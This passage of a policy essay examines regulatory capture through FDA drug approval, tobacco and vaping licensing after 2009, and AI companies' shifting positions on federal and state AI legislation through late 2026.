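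Together these factors account for as much as 70 percent of the large companies' advantage. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this advantage to familiarity and entering a disease market early, but the evidence for early entry is weaker. The tenth drug for a disease took about two months longer than the first, and this difference disappeared when the researchers compared drugs within broad disease categories. Information about patients and diseases was also missing for many drugs.

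The FDA's familiarity with a company is a stronger explanation, although a large company may instead have learned how to write a good application. The researchers doubt this because older companies did not get faster approvals, and because past submissions mattered more for companies that had recently merged. A merged company usually keeps its regulatory staff, but the FDA has to learn how the new company works. The researchers accept that this evidence does not settle the question.

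The researchers found little support for political influence. Foreign companies waited about two months less than American ones, although they have less access to American politics. Lobbying spending had no consistent effect once the researchers accounted for past submissions. But they had to use lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 for the whole period, and drug companies mostly lobby about things other than drug approvals. A company could also influence the general rules without getting special treatment for its own drugs.

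More money and staff for the regulator may reduce the advantage of being familiar to it. After drug companies began paying user fees in 1992, the effect of past submissions fell by about half. But the overall advantage of large companies stayed almost the same, so familiarity explains less of it in the later years.

The test covers only drugs that reached the FDA as full applications, so it leaves out small companies that abandoned a drug during clinical trials. The FDA also oversees those trials, which usually take longer than the final review. The study is good evidence against simple favoritism in the final review, but it does not contradict Thomas's finding that regulation reduced small companies' research productivity.

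### What the cost of a new drug includes

People often cite the cost of developing a drug as though it were the price of FDA approval. Most estimates actually combine three things:

- direct spending on research and trials for the drug;
- spending on other drugs that failed;
- the cost of capital, meaning what investors could have earned by putting the money elsewhere.

The cost of capital matters a great deal because development is slow. At a rate of 10.5 percent a year, $100 million spent eight years before approval counts as about $222 million.

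| Estimate | Drugs studied | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues (2016) | 106 drugs from 10 companies | Confidential company survey | Mean of $2.6 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues (2020) | 63 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018 | Public financial reports | Median of $985 million, mean of $1.3 billion |
| RAND (2025) | 38 drugs approved in 2019 | Size and length of trials, with public spending data | Median of $708 million, mean of $1.3 billion |

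All three estimates include failures and the cost of capital. *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Joseph DiMasi and his co-authors, puts actual spending at about $1.4 billion and adds about $1.2 billion for the cost of capital. Its figures came from companies that other researchers can't identify, and DiMasi's research center at Tufts University gets some of its funding from the industry.

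*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, by Olivier Wouters and his co-authors, uses public accounts. Many large companies do not report spending on each drug, so the sample leans toward smaller companies. The research organization RAND found that excluding the two most expensive drugs lowered its mean estimate of development cost per drug from $1.3 billion to $950 million. Its median for direct spending, before adding failures and the cost of capital, was $150 million.

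None of these figures measures the cost of regulation. Without the FDA, companies would still test drugs, because doctors want evidence and injured patients can sue, and many drugs would still fail because they do not work. Regulation is responsible only for the trials, failures and delays it adds. Estimating their cost requires a comparison such as the British one, because a total of $1 billion or $2.6 billion does not separate them from the rest.

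### Small companies came back

Small companies do much of the early work in drug research today, so approval has not permanently shut them out. The Congressional Budget Office reported in *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021) that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue were developing more than 70 percent of the nearly 3,000 drugs in phase III trials, usually the last stage before a company applies for approval. The research firm IQVIA estimated in 2022 that small companies working without a larger partner had 65 percent of all drugs in development, up from about a third in 2001.

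According to the Budget Office, very small companies, with less than $100 million in annual revenue, had developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. But small companies often license a promising drug to a large company or sell themselves to one. The large company can then pay for the last trials, handle the application and market the drug.

FREOPP, a US think tank, argues that large companies acquire start-ups after the innovation has taken place, and that most of these start-ups could have won FDA approval on their own. If so, start-ups don't sell mainly to get approval. A large company's sales force and its experience with insurers and foreign markets may matter more to them than its experience with the FDA.

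Thomas could still be right about the decades he studied, even though small companies have returned. Biotechnology, venture capital and a market for patents have since made it easier to start a drug company, and there might be even more start-ups under lighter rules. Small companies are also independent in a different way now. They can discover a drug and make money from it without ever selling it to patients, but large companies still control much of the route to market.

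### What companies and patients get from approval

A count of new drugs also leaves out part of the value of FDA approval. Doctors can't easily tell whether a new drug works, and may not trust tests that the manufacturer paid for. Independent testing is hard to sell, because people who haven't paid for the results can still use them. Peltzman recognized that regulation could therefore encourage innovation. If the FDA provides a trusted judgment, demand for new drugs could rise by enough to outweigh the cost of obtaining approval, and companies would introduce more of them. The fall in new drugs after 1962 suggests that the cost outweighed any such increase in demand, at least in the first years.

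Unknown companies may gain the most from this trust because, unlike famous manufacturers, they have no reputation with doctors. FDA approval shows that a start-up's drug has met the same standard as a famous manufacturer's. Investors and potential buyers can rely on the approval too, which probably helps a small company raise money or sell a successful drug.

There were also more ineffective drugs than Peltzman's results suggest. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved on safety alone, with help from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about three in ten. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, while Peltzman's main estimates covered only new chemical entities. He acknowledged that leaving out combinations might matter, because the American Medical Association was very critical of them.

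The review does not report how much patients spent on the ineffective products or how many went without better treatment while taking them. Without those figures, it can't show that the efficacy rule's benefits exceeded the losses Peltzman estimated. It does show that he measured the rule's costs more completely than its benefits.

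## A licensing system in operation: tobacco and vaping since 2009

The 2009 tobacco law set up a licensing system that Philip Morris, the market leader, had lobbied for, mainly to repair its reputation. In September 2026 two of its sister companies sued the FDA over how it reviews new products, complaining that unlicensed competitors were taking their customers.

### How a product gets permission

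A tobacco product needs the FDA's permission if it reached the US market after 15 February 2007, the Act's cut-off date, or if its maker has changed it since then. The FDA interprets this strictly. According to Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), filed in that lawsuit, a cigarette company needs authorization even to switch the antimicrobial agent in the paper around a filter.

The FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, a report to Congress for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, describes three routes to market for a new product:

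| Route | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Substantial equivalence | The product has the same characteristics as one from before the cut-off date (or one the FDA has already found equivalent), or its differences raise no new questions of public health |
| Exemption from substantial equivalence | The company has made only a minor change to an additive in a legal product |
| Premarket tobacco application | Selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health" |

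The premarket tobacco application is by far the hardest route. The FDA has to weigh the product's effect on the whole population, including whether it makes current users more or less likely to quit and other people more or less likely to start. An e-cigarette can be much less harmful than a cigarette and still fail if the FDA expects it to attract many teenagers and help few smokers.

The Act gives the FDA 180 days from receiving an application to decide. If the agency misses the deadline, the product remains illegal, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a separate lawsuit, notes. For a company that obeys the law, a slow decision therefore has the same effect on sales as a refusal.

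At first the Act covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco, but it let the FDA add other tobacco products by regulation. In 2016 the FDA added nearly all of them, including e-cigarettes and under-the-lip nicotine pouches. Congress added synthetic nicotine in 2022. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, no e-cigarettes or pouches were on the market by the cut-off date, so their makers usually have no old product to compare theirs with. Every e-cigarette and pouch the FDA has authorized went through the full application.

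Cigarettes thus have an easier route to market than most of the products that might replace them. Stigler listed policies that hold back substitutes among the things an industry wants from the state, and this looks like one of them. But the FDA made the extension itself, seven years after the Act, and cited the danger of nicotine to adolescents. By then the big cigarette companies were also selling e-cigarettes, and the new requirement applied to them too.

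E-cigarettes were already in shops across the country, and the FDA let them stay on sale for two years while manufacturers applied and another year while they waited for an answer. In 2017 it moved the application deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as a review took. Pediatricians sued, and in 2019 a federal court in Maryland struck down the extension. Manufacturers then had to apply by 9 September 2020 and could keep selling for up to a year while they waited.

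### What an application costs

The FDA estimates that an application for one e-cigarette product costs between $28,566 and $2,595,224. The range is presumably so wide because some applicants can rely on published research while others have to run their own studies. Companies have claimed much higher costs.

This cost is almost entirely fixed, since the price of a study doesn't depend on how many units the company will sell. An application at the top of the range would take about half the annual revenue of a company with $5 million in sales, but only 0.05 percent of the revenue of one with $5 billion.

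Each flavor and strength also needs its own application. Altria's subsidiary Helix filed 45 in May 2020 for its On! pouches. At the bottom of the FDA's cost range, applications for 45 e-cigarettes would cost about $1.3 million in total, although a company can bundle similar products in one submission and would probably reuse some studies.

The kind of evidence the FDA wants also matters, because a large tobacco company can pay for a randomized trial much more easily than a small maker of e-cigarette liquids can. NicQuid, one such maker, applied in 2020 to sell flavors that included Strawberry-Peach, and the FDA refused in May 2024. Because sweet flavors attract teenagers, the agency wanted evidence that NicQuid's flavors help smokers quit or cut down more than tobacco flavor does. If a strawberry liquid and a tobacco-flavored one each got ten smokers in a hundred to switch, the strawberry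 liquid would have no extra benefit to set against its extra risk. According to the appeals court ruling in the case, the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the FDA objected that NicQuid had submitted surveys but no randomized trial, no study that followed smokers over time and no other equally reliable evidence.

Courts disagree about whether the FDA properly considered small companies. US law requires an agency to study how a rule will affect small businesses, unless it certifies that the rule won't significantly affect a substantial number of them. The FDA (2021) made that certification for its rule on what an application must contain. It estimated the rule's total cost at only about $4.7 million a year, partly because it had already counted the basic cost of e-cigarette applications in its analysis of the 2016 extension. Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit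 Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule* reports that an appeals court panel accepted this approach. Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Court Finds FDA Likely Failed to Assess Economic Impact of PMTA* (2026) reports that another federal court called the certification "facially false" in a preliminary ruling for a small pouch maker.

### Millions of applications and few licenses

The FDA received more than 25 million premarket tobacco applications in the two years to October 2021. By then it had decided fewer than 5 percent of them and authorized three products. It had turned away another 6.4 million as incomplete or badly prepared. The number of serious products waiting was smaller than these totals, because one company, JD Nova Group, had applied for about 4.5 million products.

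The FDA has rejected tens of millions of applications, according to *Altria sues FDA over tobacco product review system* (Rumney and Stempel, 2026). In its complaint, Helix Innovations calculates from the agency's figures that about 130,900 applications were still pending in March 2026, although the complaint's introduction puts the backlog in the millions.

The results for fiscal 2025 show how differently the system treats old and new kinds of product:

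| Fiscal 2025 | E-cigarettes (premarket applications) | Cigarettes (equivalence reports and exemption requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 24,766 | 154 |
| Denied | 187,071 | 653 |
| Authorized | 5 | 47 |
| Still pending | 145,566 | 660 |

The FDA authorized about 7 percent of the cigarettes it decided on, but only about one in 37,000 e-cigarettes. The comparison is rough, because e-cigarette makers had submitted huge batches of weak applications. The agency received no full premarket applications for cigarettes that year and had none pending, so nobody was trying to introduce a cigarette that differed much from the old ones.

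In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 39 authorized e-cigarettes. They belong to four brands:

- Vuse, owned by Reynolds, which is now part of British American Tobacco;
- Logic, owned by Japan Tobacco;
- NJOY, owned by Altria;
- Juul, owned by Juul Labs, in which Altria held a 35 percent stake until 2023.

The first three devices the FDA authorized were Vuse and Logic products with less than 1 percent of convenience-store sales, according to *Court Orders FDA PMTA Progress Reports*, an article on the vaping trade site Vaping360. The article also says the FDA sent form-letter denials to small, independent companies for nearly all their flavored products.

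NJOY was a small, independent company when the FDA authorized its Ace device in April 2022, so this list of owners is weaker evidence than it seems that licensing favored cigarette companies. Altria, a cigarette company, bought NJOY the following year for about $2.75 billion. The license probably made NJOY more attractive to a buyer.

On 5 May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorized four products from Glas, an American company outside the big tobacco groups, bringing the total number of authorized products to at least 43. Two of the four, Gold and Sapphire, are the first authorized e-cigarettes with a flavor other than tobacco or menthol. Users have to prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone, and it stops working when away from the phone. Glas won authorization by making the product hard for teenagers to use, and did not have to prove that its flavors help more smokers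 quit.

Large companies also won the early licenses for pouches. The first 20 went to Zyn, owned by Philip Morris International, which separated from Altria in 2008. Helix received six in December 2025 and six more in August 2026.

### Six thousand products without a license

More than 6,000 types of e-cigarette were on sale in the United States in March 2026, according to GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026), and fewer than one in 150 of them had a license.

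Sellers of unauthorized e-cigarettes faced little risk of federal enforcement. The Justice Department took fewer than 20 enforcement actions a year over these products from 2022 to 2024. The number rose to about 58 in 2025, after states began to report sellers. Department officials told GAO that they depend heavily on the FDA to refer cases.

FDA inspectors visited about 119,000 tobacco shops in fiscal 2025, mainly to check for sales to minors. The agency sent these shops about 11,600 warning letters over underage sales, but only about 120 over unauthorized products. It sought fines of a little over $21,000 each from about 20 shops for selling unauthorized products.

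Enforcement at the border has grown faster. In the same year the FDA and the customs service seized more than 6.5 million e-cigarettes in two operations. The seized products were worth well over $100 million, and nearly all came from China. The FDA refused entry to more than 9,000 tobacco products, up from 100 two years earlier.

The FDA also knows little about the companies behind these products. Only US manufacturers have to register their factories, and the agency did not propose extending the requirement to foreign ones until June 2026. It can easily find a company with an American factory and a well-known brand. Many small companies are easy to find too. About 800 of the roughly 1,100 manufacturers that the FDA inspected in fiscal 2025 were vape shops.

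Bartel and Thomas argued that uneven enforcement of a law can put some of the firms it covers at a disadvantage, and that large firms usually gain. But in vaping, companies of every size that obeyed the law paid for studies and waited, while sellers who ignored it took their customers.

The licensing system may still have helped reduce youth vaping. The FDA says flavors account for much of vaping's appeal to young people, and in 2020 it prioritized enforcement against sweet-flavored cartridges like those for Juul devices. Many teenagers then switched to disposable e-cigarettes such as Elf Bar, but youth vaping has still fallen since its peak in 2019. The Fifth Circuit cites the FDA's observation that the decline coincided with stricter enforcement. This correlation doesn't show that enforcement caused the decline, since other things also changed in those years, including the pandemic.

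### Altria goes to court

Large tobacco companies had begun to ignore the licensing system themselves. In August 2025, NJOY sued the FDA in Louisiana over an appeal that the agency had left undecided for nearly three years. Altria announced the same day that it would launch a new pouch brand without authorization, as Reynolds had already done with flavored disposable vapes, according to Vaping360's *Big Tobacco Is Fed Up With the FDA*.

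On 2 September 2026 Helix, NJOY, a state retailers' association and two liquor stores filed the larger lawsuit in Lubbock, Texas. They object to the FDA's 2021 rule on applications, especially how it counts the 180 days. Under the rule, the agency first decides whether to accept an application, then whether to file it, and only then reviews the science. The 180 days start once the FDA has all the information it needs. That usually includes product samples, which the applicant can't send until the agency has accepted the application.

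Helix and NJOY give several examples:

- One group of Helix applications waited 321 days for acceptance alone.
- The FDA refused another group after 179 days because Helix had used an old version of a form.
- Helix's 45 applications from May 2020 had waited more than 2,270 days.
- The fastest authorization that either company received took 361 days, which the FDA described as record time.

This is one side's account, but an official audit supports much of it. In 2023 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department examined the reviews of 15 authorized products. The scientific stage alone had taken between 483 and 633 days. FDA staff had started counting the 180-day review period late because they thought it almost impossible to review millions of products in that time.

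The companies are less convincing when they blame the 2021 rule for a flood of unauthorized products, many of them Chinese. When the rule took effect, about 17 million applications were already pending, and Helix's oldest had been waiting for about 18 months. Faster decisions would help companies that apply but would do much less about sellers who never apply, because those sellers depend on weak enforcement.

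The companies want the court to strike down the 2021 rule and send the FDA back to write a better one. They also want an order barring the agency from enforcing the licensing requirement against any Helix or NJOY product whose application has been pending for more than 180 days. The order would not cover other manufacturers, so a small company with an equally old application would have to bring its own case.

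Altria's subsidiaries still say they want premarket review with high standards, and their case relies on the deadline in the Act that Philip Morris supported. When the FDA published a draft of the rule in 2019, Altria had warned that the rule would cause "indefinite delay".

Reynolds's vape and pouch subsidiaries have asked to join the case, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. In 2009 Reynolds sued to stop parts of the Act, while Altria, the market leader, wanted the license and stayed out of the suit. The two companies now have the same complaint about how the law works.

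On 28 September, less than four weeks after the lawsuit, the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing the 2021 rule. It cited the lawsuit, the illegal market and the pace at which companies introduce new products. It did not concede that the rule is unlawful, and it is still reviewing applications.

The industry had also lobbied hard outside the courts. Tobacco companies gave millions of dollars to President Trump's campaign, his inauguration and his White House ballroom project. Rumney and Stempel report that the companies' efforts helped secure the first licenses for flavored vapes, a faster process for pouches and a softer enforcement policy. The incumbents were trying to loosen the rules, which counts as capture only in the broader sense, and only if the change harms the public. Quicker licenses for products that help smokers quit might benefit the public.

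Altria and other companies that sell traditional tobacco also fund all of the FDA's tobacco work, through fees of up to $712 million a year. E-cigarette makers pay no fees, even though e-cigarettes take up a large part of the agency's time. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to choose this arrangement.

### The enforcement guidance and the small companies

On 8 May 2026 the FDA published guidance that made some unlicensed e-cigarettes and pouches a low priority for enforcement. To qualify, a product needs a pending application, filed after 3 November 2021, that has passed the acceptance and filing checks. Neither check assesses the product's effect on public health. The agency said it would publish a list of qualifying products.

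Seven health organizations, a pediatrician and a parent sued in July. The organizations include the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the heart and lung associations, and the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm. The same movement negotiated the Act's terms with Philip Morris and is now defending the licensing requirement without the company. The groups argue that the FDA cannot suspend a requirement that Congress wrote into law, and that thousands of products could qualify. They also point out that the FDA commissioner who extended the deadline in 2017 later acknowledged an "epidemic-level rise" in youth vaping.

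The guidance helps some small companies. The maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavored e-liquid, has asked to defend the guidance in court because its products might otherwise have to be withdrawn from sale, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*. The cut-off date seems to exclude Helix's oldest applications, although Helix and NJOY have asked the FDA to list several of their other products.

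Small companies also won in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On 19 August 2026 it threw out the FDA's refusals of products from NicQuid and several other vape companies. It held that the FDA had turned the comparison with tobacco-flavored products into a binding rule without first notifying the public and letting it comment. This was a separate issue from the one the Supreme Court decided in 2025, when it ruled that the agency had not unlawfully changed its position on the evidence it wanted for sweet flavors.

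The practical gain is limited. NicQuid applied in 2020 and six years later has won only the right to another decision, since the court did not order the FDA to authorize anything. The agency can still consider comparisons between flavors, as Keller and Heckman, a law firm on the winning side, acknowledges.

### Cigarettes since the Act

Cigarettes are a better test of whether the Act protected Philip Morris, because the rules on them have been enforced. Distributors need state licenses and put a tax stamp on each pack, so a new cigarette can't easily reach ordinary shops without the authorities noticing. The 2007 cut-off protects the established brands, and no company has a full application pending for a new kind of cigarette.

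Philip Morris's market share fell from about 51 percent in 2009 to roughly 45 percent by the mid-2020s, whereas the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that the Act would have increased it. The share fell partly because some smokers moved to cheaper brands that were already on the market. Reynolds, which had called the bill anti-competitive, bought Lorillard in 2015 and gained its Newport brand.

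Market share can fall while profits rise, however. Philip Morris sells fewer than half as many cigarettes as it did in 2008, but Altria's operating profit from smoked products has roughly doubled because it kept raising prices. The Act may have helped by making it harder for a new discount brand to enter and undercut Marlboro. But cigarette companies had been raising prices for decades before 2009, and addicted smokers tend to keep buying, so it's impossible to tell from the profits alone how much the Act contributed.

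An event study would be a more direct test, but it would work poorly for the Act because investors learned of its chances of passing gradually, over several years. The House passed its version of the bill on 2 April 2009, the day after a federal tax increase of 62 cents a pack took effect. A movement in Altria's share price that week could reflect the bill, the tax or the stock market's recovery from the financial crisis.

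The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement is a clearer comparison. The four largest cigarette companies, including Philip Morris, settled lawsuits by 46 states and agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years. Each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells, so the settlement works much like a tax on each pack. Philip Morris and Reynolds immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack.

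The payments initially gave outsiders an advantage, although critics called the arrangement a cartel that the states had approved. A company that had not signed owed nothing under the settlement and could undercut those that had. Smaller companies that signed early paid nothing on sales up to about their previous level, another form of grandfathering. The four original signatories' combined market share fell from about 97 percent before the settlement to around 85 percent a decade later. Philip Morris kept about half of the market throughout, so the other three accounted for most of the decline.

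The big companies that signed the settlement foresaw that its payments would protect them only if their competitors had to pay too. The settlement therefore encouraged states to pass laws requiring companies that had not signed to deposit a similar amount per cigarette in escrow, as security against future lawsuits. But the original formula let a company that sold in only a few states recover most of its deposit, and the states took several years to close this loophole. The settlement also lets the signatories pay less if they lose market share to non-signatories and a state has not diligently enforced its escrow law.

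Vaping companies have since had the same experience with licenses. A license shuts out rivals only where the government enforces it. Elsewhere, companies that obey the rules bear costs that their competitors avoid. An incumbent that wants protection therefore needs a regulator that can reach every seller, including those abroad. Regulators would find this difficult with AI models that anyone can download.

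## What AI companies have supported and opposed

The largest AI companies have repeatedly asked for binding rules since 2023, but none has campaigned for a single law as steadily as Philip Morris did for the tobacco bill. Several opposed the first serious bill that would have bound them, and OpenAI has changed its position more than once.

### The proposals of 2023

In June 2023, soon after Altman proposed licensing in his Senate testimony, OpenAI told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in writing that it supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had proposed licenses for such models in May.

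Also in May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a statement on governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to The Decoder, they wanted the public to set the limits on such systems democratically. They also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licenses or audits.

Anthropic, then a much smaller company, asked for less. In its own comment to the NTIA, it proposed that developers report large training runs to the government and let outside experts test their models before release. It also asked for guidance on antitrust law, so that competitors could cooperate on safety.

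Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was giving governments the same message as Altman. But Google and OpenAI disagreed about the method. Google told the NTIA that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, and it opposed a new AI department.

Meta publishes the weights of many of its models, so a licensing rule threatened its strategy more directly. In October 2023 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for regulatory capture.

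OpenAI was less keen on the EU's AI Act, which was close to passing. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the Act's high-risk category. Altman had asked Congress for a future agency whose rules nobody had written, so the request placed little burden on OpenAI.

### The fight over state laws

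California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and made them liable if they failed to. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should handle such risks. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned OpenAI's competitor xAI, supported it.

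Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the next state bills dropped some of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, such as developer liability, and focused on transparency. At the same time, companies and investors were asking for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws.

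| | SB 1047 (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | Federal limits on state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked the state to accept compliance with EU or federal standards instead | Asked for them |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |
| Google | Opposed | A trade group it belongs to wanted changes | Asked for them |
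| Meta | Opposed | A trade group it belongs to wanted changes | Funded campaigns against state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Wanted Congress to act instead | Supported |

The trade group in the table is the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Two other associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright. Companies can oppose a bill through an association without publicly opposing it themselves, so a record based on their own statements probably understates their opposition.

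The ten-year ban proposed in Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI and set no federal rules instead. Amodei called it too blunt in *The New York Times* in June 2025, and the Senate removed it the following month by 99 votes to 1.

New York's RAISE Act divided the industry along similar lines. While the legislature was considering the bill in 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that parts of it were too broad and could hurt smaller companies. A company that wanted to burden smaller competitors would have no obvious reason to raise this objection, though companies can also cite small firms when they simply want a weaker bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final law in December 2025, after the governor had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's.

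### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying filings show that the firms most often accused of seeking protective regulation were not the biggest spenders. In 2024, Meta spent about $24.4 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. These totals can't be compared directly because Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. US law requires companies to name the bills they lobbied on, but not to state whether they supported or opposed them.

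Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups announce their aims. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). The group supports one national framework instead of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. It raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own super PACs to oppose state AI rules.

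On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Opponents of state regulation had several times as much money at the time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that AI money in the 2028 presidential race is likely to far exceed what the two sides spent on the 2026 midterm elections.

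Brockman, OpenAI's president, has used his own money, not the company's, to pay for campaigns against lawmakers who wrote state AI rules. OpenAI has supported some of those rules, so his donations make it harder to tell what the company wants.

By May 2026, opponents of federal AI laws had spent a year disrupting executive orders and delaying a federal framework, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Congress had passed nothing, and states such as Illinois had gone ahead with their own bills.

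### What the companies asked for in 2026

In June, Amodei (2026) explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had asked for so little until then. Like other advocates of AI safety, it had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data about AI's effect on jobs. He wrote that these were "not enough" but had seemed all that was possible. He now wanted governments to be able to block dangerous systems, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*.

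OpenAI also moved back toward regulation. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. Nine days later Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, supported the FRONTIER Act's proposal to require independent audits of the largest developers, though OpenAI supported only parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes the audit requirement as the first federal requirement of its kind that OpenAI had backed.

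Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

On 30 November both companies published proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies;
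- speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole job of improving AI;
- control over the pace of frontier development.

Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had already begun to follow some of his proposals voluntarily. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas met with a chilly reception outside the company.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. This resembles a license, but they did not name an issuer. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a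 company that broke the rules.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed this measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores. The choice of measure matters commercially because it would help determine which company reached a limit first. Yandle's bootleggers likewise cared more about the details of a rule than its principle.

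By early December there were three federal proposals. Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Altman's 2023 idea, since it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act is the closest to the proposals of 30 November, since it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. In September, OpenAI supported the audits in the original version of FRONTIER. The essays by Amodei and by Altman and Brockman set out principles without endorsing a bill.

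### Anthropic's leaked draft

The best evidence of the terms a leading AI company would accept is a leaked draft bill. *Politico* published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, on 16 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

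Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

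In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim concedes that some provisions, such as those on company security, improved on the FRONTIER Act as it then stood.

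Anthropic had a particular reason to fear government discretion, because the Commerce Department had earlier imposed export controls on its Fable model. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that the decision may have been justified but relied on improvised and legally doubtful powers and gave the company no due process. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from an unpredictable administration.

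Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz replies that the omissions still matter because a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Cimino called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

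The draft has much in common with Philip Morris's model legislation. Both companies supported a federal regulator while limiting its power over their main product, and both wanted federal law to restrict what states could do. The timing is similar too. Philip Morris expected better terms from the Congress of 2001 than from a later one, and Anthropic circulated its draft shortly before an election that gave Democrats control of both houses from January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the new Congress to be more willing to regulate AI. No published document shows that Anthropic timed the draft with this in mind.

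However, the leaked terms fit poorly with a plan to raise rivals' costs. Outside evaluators would not have needed a license, and the developers could have paid them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Such audits would be bad for safety, but small developers could afford them more easily than the strict, expensive audits that a company trying to exclude newcomers would want.

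The advocacy groups did not join Anthropic in supporting the draft. A month before the leak, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Encode, Consumer Reports and other organizations had asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set safety standards and to preserve strong state laws. This split is closer to the one in 2001, when the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called the bill that Philip Morris supported a sham, than to the compromise of 2004.

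### Does the industry split as cigarette makers did?

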